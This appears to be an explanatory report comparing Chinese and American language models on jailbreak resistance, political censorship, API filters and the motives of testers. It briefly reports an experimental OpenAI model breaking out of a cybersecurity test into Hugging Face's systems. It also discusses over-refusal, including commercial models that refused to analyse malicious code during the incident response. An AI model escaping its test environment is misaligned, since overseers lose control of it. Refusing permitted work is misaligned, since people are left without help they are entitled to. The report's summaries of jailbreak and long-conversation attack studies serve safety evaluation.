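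Some refusals come entirely from filters on the developer's API. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company finances through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 through another provider. Filters at Moonshot and Z.ai also blocked questions about a report by the American clothing company Ralph Lauren because it mentioned disruption from protests in Hong Kong. A bank that runs Kimi on its own servers would avoid these filters, but any political training in the weights would remain.

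It is less clear how easily users can remove that training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes edited versions of R1 that answer sensitive questions and keep most of the model's ability. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance. Both findings can be true, since a refusal is easy to recognise and train away, while a slant may affect thousands of answers that otherwise look normal.

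### Political words and insecure code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek R1. It ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the answers. It changed the model's general instructions by adding phrases about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details should have made no difference to the code's security. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the instructions, including one with nothing added, and sent every prompt five times. Another language model then graded the security of each answer.

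R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the instructions, and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43% as "almost 50%".

Each combination produced 250 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points if the answers are independent. The Tibet result is a little more than twice that. Chance alone could easily produce one or two results as large among 120 combinations, although this one would be fairly good evidence if it were the only combination tested. CrowdStrike's more convincing evidence is its broader finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

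R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the whole answer in its reasoning before refusing. The effect on refusals is much larger than the effect on security, and it must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the party's positions might have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which could then have made its code worse.

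Other explanations fit the results about as well. R1's training data may contain fewer examples of good code near these words. The tendency to refuse may also interfere with the answers R1 does give, making them shorter or less complete. Any tense or unusual setting might also worsen the model's code. CrowdStrike's phrases included the Islamic State. If code for that group got worse by the same amount, the cause would probably not be specific to Chinese politics, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for that group.

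The grader may also have made errors. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, but the same political words in the code could have affected its judgement. Regrading the answers with those words removed would show whether they did. For the two Western models it discusses, CrowdStrike gives security rates only for prompts without political phrases, so the experiment can't show whether those models have trigger words of their own.

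### Slants in American models

American models also treat some governments differently from others. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It chose five places that punish such criticism (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and five that allow it. The Board used American cloud services with their filters switched off, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the results.

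| Model | Refusals, places that allow criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model, and the gaps for Gemini 3 Pro and Llama were about as wide as DeepSeek's. Some refusals cited local laws or possible danger to the user, but the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. Grok and Gemini 3 Flash never refused, so developers can avoid this pattern. The Board grouped China with four other countries and asked only in English, so its results do not contradict the larger differences that Liu and colleagues found on China. In their study, American models refused 22.9%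 of the requests about China and none of the foreign ones.

American models can also repeat Chinese state media without refusing anything. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. If there were no difference between the languages, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were.

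The same researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 examples of scripted Chinese news. The resulting model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training data can therefore slant a model without any instruction to censor. This could explain part of what CAISI measured in DeepSeek and Kimi, as well as the low but non-zero scores of the American models.

### Who decides what is inaccurate?

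CAISI's word "inaccurate" fits some political answers better than others. Anyone can check that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize and was not a Japanese scientist. Taiwan's status, however, is disputed between governments, including the US government, which CAISI is part of, and the dispute is partly about law and values. An answer that gives only Beijing's position is one-sided, but calling it false requires a standard that both sides could accept.

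Pan and Xu's accuracy test relies less on political judgement. For each question, they listed basic facts that a correct answer must include. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, must say that Gao is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. This method works for questions about people and events but not for questions about opinions, and someone still has to choose which facts are essential.

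Liu and colleagues changed only the country in each request, so they did not have to decide whether a petition was justified or a government deserved criticism. An even-handed model would treat the same request alike whether it was set in Beijing or Atlanta. CAISI could do something similar by adding questions about American government narratives, with talking points chosen by people outside both governments.

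## Is the gap due to Chinese rules, to open weights or to the tests?

Most of the gap seems to come from what each developer trained its model to refuse. Open weights account for part of it, and so do the filters that American companies run around their models, though nobody has properly measured the filters' share. Chinese rules help explain the political refusals, but they explain weak refusals on other topics less well, because developers under the same rules get very different results and some American and European models are just as weak.

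### Chinese and other open-weight models in the same tests

DeepSeek and Claude differ in openness as well as country of origin, since DeepSeek publishes its weights and Anthropic doesn't. Much of the safety gap disappears when Chinese models are compared with open-weight models from other countries.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco found that attacks in long conversations succeeded 71% of the time on average against three Chinese models and 60% against five others. Among those five, the average was 90% for the models from Meta and Mistral, higher than for the Chinese models, and 40% for those from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

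*SafetyFlow* (2025), an automated benchmark of harmful prompts, also ranks Chinese and American open-weight models in a mixed order. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B gave safe responses 87.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 85.8%, compared with 82.9% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 81.3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Z.ai's GLM-4-32B scored lowest of these at 69.7%. OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 scored 90.1%, about two points more than Qwen3-8B.

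Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested 121 models in *aiXamine*, the broadest comparison. They ran most open-weight models on their own servers, used APIs for the closed models and DeepSeek R1, and left any filters on. The jailbreak score averages three tests, including one of adaptive attacks, in which a second model keeps rewriting the jailbreak.

| Model | Weights | Adaptive attacks resisted | Jailbreak score | Harmless requests answered |
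|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 99% | 99.5 | 79.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | Closed | 96% | 98.5 | 82.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 88% | 91.9 | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 75% | 90.2 | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 47% | 73.6 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 20% | 70.3 | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 11% | 51.8 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 5% | 51.4 | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 2% | 47.8 | 94.0% |

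Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights are open predicts its rank. A Chinese open-weight model scored highest, and DeepSeek R1 did about as well as GPT-4o, a closed American model.

Qwen's jailbreak score may overstate how well it resists attacks, because all three tests are public and Alibaba could have trained the model on them. None of the three resembles Cisco's long conversations, in which an older Qwen model did badly. On plain safety tests, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6, compared with 97.4 for DeepSeek R1. Nearly all of that shortfall came from two of the nine tests, which could mean a narrow weakness or a disagreement with those tests' graders.

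The size of the remaining gap depends on which non-Chinese model is used for comparison. DeepSeek's models trailed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by 40 percentage points in Cisco's long conversations and by 40 points on the Qatari jailbreak score. The matching figures are a coincidence, since the two studies used different model versions and attacks. There is hardly any gap with Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's models did slightly better than Llama in both studies and in *SafetyFlow*, and R1 and Llama were almost level in Cisco's first test, in January 2025.

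OpenAI's results also show that a developer can publish weights without weakening a model's refusals. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts both models within one or two points of OpenAI's closed o4-mini on a standard test of disallowed requests. Nearly all recent models do well on that test, so o4-mini's score is easy to match. But both gpt-oss models also tended to beat o4-mini by a clear margin on a harder test.

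The Chinese models look most alike in biology. In Reflection's test, all eight refused far fewer high-risk requests than gpt-oss did, but so did two of the non-Chinese models.

People can remove trained refusals from any open-weight model, whoever made it, so tests that rely on prompts give only a lower bound on how much the model could be misused.

### Filters on one side of the comparison

In its July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI left the developers' filters on for the American models, ran the Chinese models without filters, and included no American open-weight model. The two groups therefore differed in developer, type of weights and filtering, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

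In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, the compliance rate was 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for the American models. A filter could account for much of that gap. Suppose a model's weights comply with 40% of jailbroken requests and a filter stops four fifths of those answers. The tester would measure a compliance rate of 8%. A model whose weights complied with 94% would also come out at about 8% if its filter stopped 91% of the answers. If the American models had filters in CAISI's test, readers can infer little from the 8% alone about how well their developers trained them.

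One of the four American models in the 2025 study was gpt-oss, which runs without a developer's filter when people use the downloaded weights. NIST published only a combined American rate for jailbreaks, and Ticong gives a range of 5–12% without naming the models it covers. If gpt-oss was among them, then even without a filter it complied with at most 12% of the requests, so filters could explain only a small part of the difference from DeepSeek.

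CAISI used the uneven set-up because it matches what users get. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 to commit a crime faces no filter, while Anthropic's customers can't switch off the company's filters. This comparison is right for estimating how easily people could misuse each product, but not for judging how well Z.ai trained its model.

CAISI's test of the bare weights also fits a third kind of user badly. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own server would presumably add a filter, which would make its system safer than the weights CAISI tested. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it benefits if regulators accept this view, but the hospital example suggests he is right.

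CAISI could have measured the filters' effect by giving the malicious requests to the unfiltered American models from its capability tests. The results would have shown how much of the American advantage came from training, though the American companies might not have wanted them published. CAISI could also have added a free filter, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, to GLM-5.2 to see how much protection a careful user could regain.

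The best evidence that filters don't explain the whole gap comes from Gray Swan's hijacking contest, in which the company asked developers to switch their filters off. Claude Opus 4.5 still resisted attacks far better than Kimi K2 Thinking, and most of that difference must come from the models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Kimi under the same conditions, so the result is better evidence about Anthropic than about American developers in general.

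Other settings can matter as much as a filter. In Cisco's tests of closed models, long conversations got past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, according to SiliconANGLE. That 45-point difference is four times as large as the one between the Chinese and other open-weight models in Cisco's earlier study. Results also depend on the type of attack. In the Qatari jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst attack categories were 47 points apart on average, so a tester who used only one kind of attack could easily reverse the order of two models.

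### The same model on its developer's service and as bare weights

A direct way to settle the dispute would be to send the same harmful requests to a Chinese model through its developer's service and to a downloaded copy of the model. Apart from DeepSeek's own test of R1 with and without its filter, no published study seems to have done this. The closest outside attempt, the audit of Kimi K3, changed the reasoning setting along with the filter.

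The evidence on political censorship is better. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B censored very little when they ran the weights themselves but was strict on Alibaba's website. DeepSeek's R1 censored both when run locally and on DeepSeek's website. The effect of a website's filter therefore differs between Chinese companies, and a correction worked out for DeepSeek would not suit Alibaba.

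*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, came across the filters by accident. In the game, models had to identify one paragraph among as many as 1,024 taken at random from Wikipedia. Z.ai's service rejected every request that contained the full set, and Moonshot's rejected most of them. Neither service indicated which paragraph had caused the rejection, so the researchers repeatedly split the set and resubmitted the parts, which took 105 requests for Moonshot.

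The three triggers they found were paragraphs about a class of Taiwanese warships, a Chinese intellectual purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist. They traced all three on Moonshot's service but only the Cheng paragraph on Z.ai's, where they stopped searching after finding one. The Cheng paragraph also mentions prostitution, in an accusation he denies, so a filter for sexual content could have caught it, but the other two have no such alternative explanation.

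These filters react to political content, but testing them on encyclopedia paragraphs is a poor way to learn how they handle dangerous requests. DeepSeek's filter did help with dangerous requests, according to the company's own figures. Turning on Moonshot's or Z.ai's filters in a CAISI test might make the models comply with fewer requests about weapons, or it might mainly lead to more political refusals.

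Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, rejecting seven of the eight full-sized games and letting the other through. A tester using the service might therefore record different "refusals" on different days even if the model hadn't changed.

American open-weight models have the same problem when testers use them through a hosting company. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) asked several models to classify 6,675 prompts, many of them requests for malicious code. The company hosting gpt-oss-120b blocked 123 prompts before they reached the model, and 115 of those came from one set of 520. A tester who counted the error messages as refusals would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's training stopped 22% of that set.

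A comparison between gpt-oss and a Chinese model is fair only if the tester runs both sets of weights or knows what each host filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, which returned errors on some sensitive questions about Taiwan. The study accessed its models only through hosted services, so it couldn't fully separate filtering from what Alibaba had trained into the model.

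### What developers choose to train

Companies that follow the same Chinese rules got different results, which suggests that the rules did not cause the weak safeguards. In Cisco's tests with long conversations, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did far worse than Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. In the Qatari tests, Alibaba's newer models ranked highest and DeepSeek R1 ranked near the bottom.

The differences fit the developers' stated priorities better. Chang and colleagues note that Meta says developers who use Llama are "in the driver seat" on safety, and that Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms. Attacks succeeded most often on these two companies' models, followed by those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose technical reports left out safety. However, a technical report is only a rough guide to what a company does, and Cisco inferred the link between priorities and attack success after seeing the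 scores.

Deniz and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they compared models that share a starting point. Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters all scored between 98.6 and 99.5 on jailbreaks, so size made almost no difference among models that Alibaba had trained in the same way. Training the same base model differently made a large difference. After DeepSeek retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to imitate R1, the model's score on language tasks with altered wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6. Another developer's retraining of the same Llama lowered the score only moderately. The larger drop shows how training for one skill can damage another, although these tasks don't involve harmful requests.

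Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team in Beijing, found a similar effect on safety itself in *ForesightSafety Bench*. They compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale, a version that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, and Speciale was more vulnerable on several measures. This is close to the comparison Cisco lacked when it suggested that R1's training might have weakened its refusals. The result makes Cisco's suggestion more plausible, though one pair of models can't show that reasoning training always has this effect.

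Some developers may also have chosen to make their models refuse less often so that they would answer more harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests that sound risky, gpt-oss-120b answered only 15% and Qwen3.5-27B 43%, while DeepSeek R1 answered 77% and Llama 95%. Across all the models in the Qatari study, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39). Claude 4.5 resisted jailbreaks well and still answered 81% of the harmless requests.

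Hugging Face ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the company's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Money may also limit safety work. Z.ai's co-founder plans to spend $1.5 billion on interpretability, about 14 times the company's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million. Z.ai would have to raise nearly all of it from investors. But Alibaba is a far larger company, and its model did much worse than Z.ai's in Cisco's long-conversation tests, so resources can't be the main explanation either.

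Chinese rules probably matter because they direct developers' attention to the risks they list. More than half of the 31 risks in the filing standard concern politics or discrimination, and none is specifically about hacking or weapons. A safety team with limited time would start with what the standard covers, and the fierce competition and frequent updates that CSET's translators describe would leave little time for anything else. This is consistent with models refusing political requests about China far more often than high-risk biology requests.

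Tong and colleagues explain the gap without relying on Chinese rules. Nearly all of the 22 Chinese and Western models they tested did well on basic content such as hate speech and privacy but much worse on newer dangers, including misuse of science and agents that act on their own. They suggest developers everywhere have had longer to collect training examples for the older risks. They also think models have largely learned to avoid suspicious words without understanding what a user intends. If so, the Chinese standard reinforces a habit shared by American companies, which have no such standard.

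### What the testers stand to gain

Three kinds of tester have an interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, but their interests would distort the results in different ways.

Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and it ran its study of open-weight models with its own commercial testing product. The abstract recommends "professional AI security solutions", and Cisco's later study of closed models contributes to the same product line. Cisco therefore has a reason to make every model look vulnerable, so its high attack success rates deserve some doubt. It has much less reason to exaggerate the difference between Chinese and American models. Its second study reflected poorly on American companies, with attack success rates of 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

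Rival laboratories benefit from a wide gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose models it tests. OpenAI had another motive when Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. It wanted to know how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add to that from models already available, so capable Chinese models made the release easier to justify. Both companies publish enough detail for others to check parts of their work, but neither is a neutral source on the size of the gap.

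CAISI's interest is political. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's published mandate refers to the systems of "adversaries". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said its DeepSeek report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report covered three models from one company, too few to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

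The choice of American models can also affect a comparison. MeriTalk pointed out that the four American models CAISI tested did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. A later version, Grok 4.1 Fast, had the worst result in Cisco's tests of closed models. Including Grok might have made the American average look worse.

Political pressure doesn't always push CAISI towards harsher findings about China. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He also cited reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. The centre had lost two leaders in a few months. Collin Burns was forced out after four days, and Chris Fall resigned after three months.

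Khanna opposes the administration, and in his letter he asks questions without proving that anyone interfered. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published in July, lacks the political questions that CAISI had put to DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. If officials choose which results appear, readers can't assume that the published ones are typical, even when each test is sound.

CAISI's findings are most believable when they don't suit the politicians it answers to, because an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to publish them. Examples include GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking and on openly malicious cyber requests.

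### Which findings have other groups repeated?

The best-established result is that DeepSeek's models are weak against jailbreaks. Cisco and CAISI both found this, and so did Deniz and colleagues in Qatar, who have no obvious stake in competition between American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek itself reported in *Nature* that jailbreaks greatly increased R1's unsafe answers when its filter was off. This is the nearest thing to a reply from the company, and it largely agrees with the outside findings. FAR.AI found the same weakness in V4 Pro in 2026.

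The claim that DeepSeek is unusually weak has held up less well. It is weak compared with Claude or gpt-oss but not with Llama, and GPT-4o did no better than R1 in the Qatari tests.

The Beijing study is even more favourable to DeepSeek. Tong and colleagues ranked Claude first for safety, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level with it or close behind, and found Gemini and Llama less consistently safe under attack. Llama looked safe when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised its rate of harmful answers at least severalfold. They don't respond directly to the American reports, but their study is the fullest Chinese counterpart to them.

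The paper's results differ from CAISI's partly because it ranks models across a broader set of 94 risks, including privacy, bias and environmental harm. A model can rank well overall and still comply with most jailbroken requests about malware. The paper comes from Chinese research institutes, which might be expected to favour Chinese models, so its ranking is more credible for putting an American company first. Cisco, Gray Swan and the Qatari researchers also found Claude among the most resistant models, so that finding no longer depends on Anthropic or its partners.

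Several groups have confirmed that Z.ai's models help with technical hacking tasks. CAISI and SaferAI saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on such tasks, and Irregular saw none from GLM-5.3. In biology, Reflection's results agree with CAISI's finding that Chinese models answer most sensitive questions, although both organisations are American and Reflection sells a competing model.

Only one group has reported each of the two best results for Chinese models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and Deniz and colleagues found near-perfect resistance to jailbreaks in Qwen3.5. Both groups used attacks that the developers could have trained against, so repeating the tests with new attacks would be especially useful.
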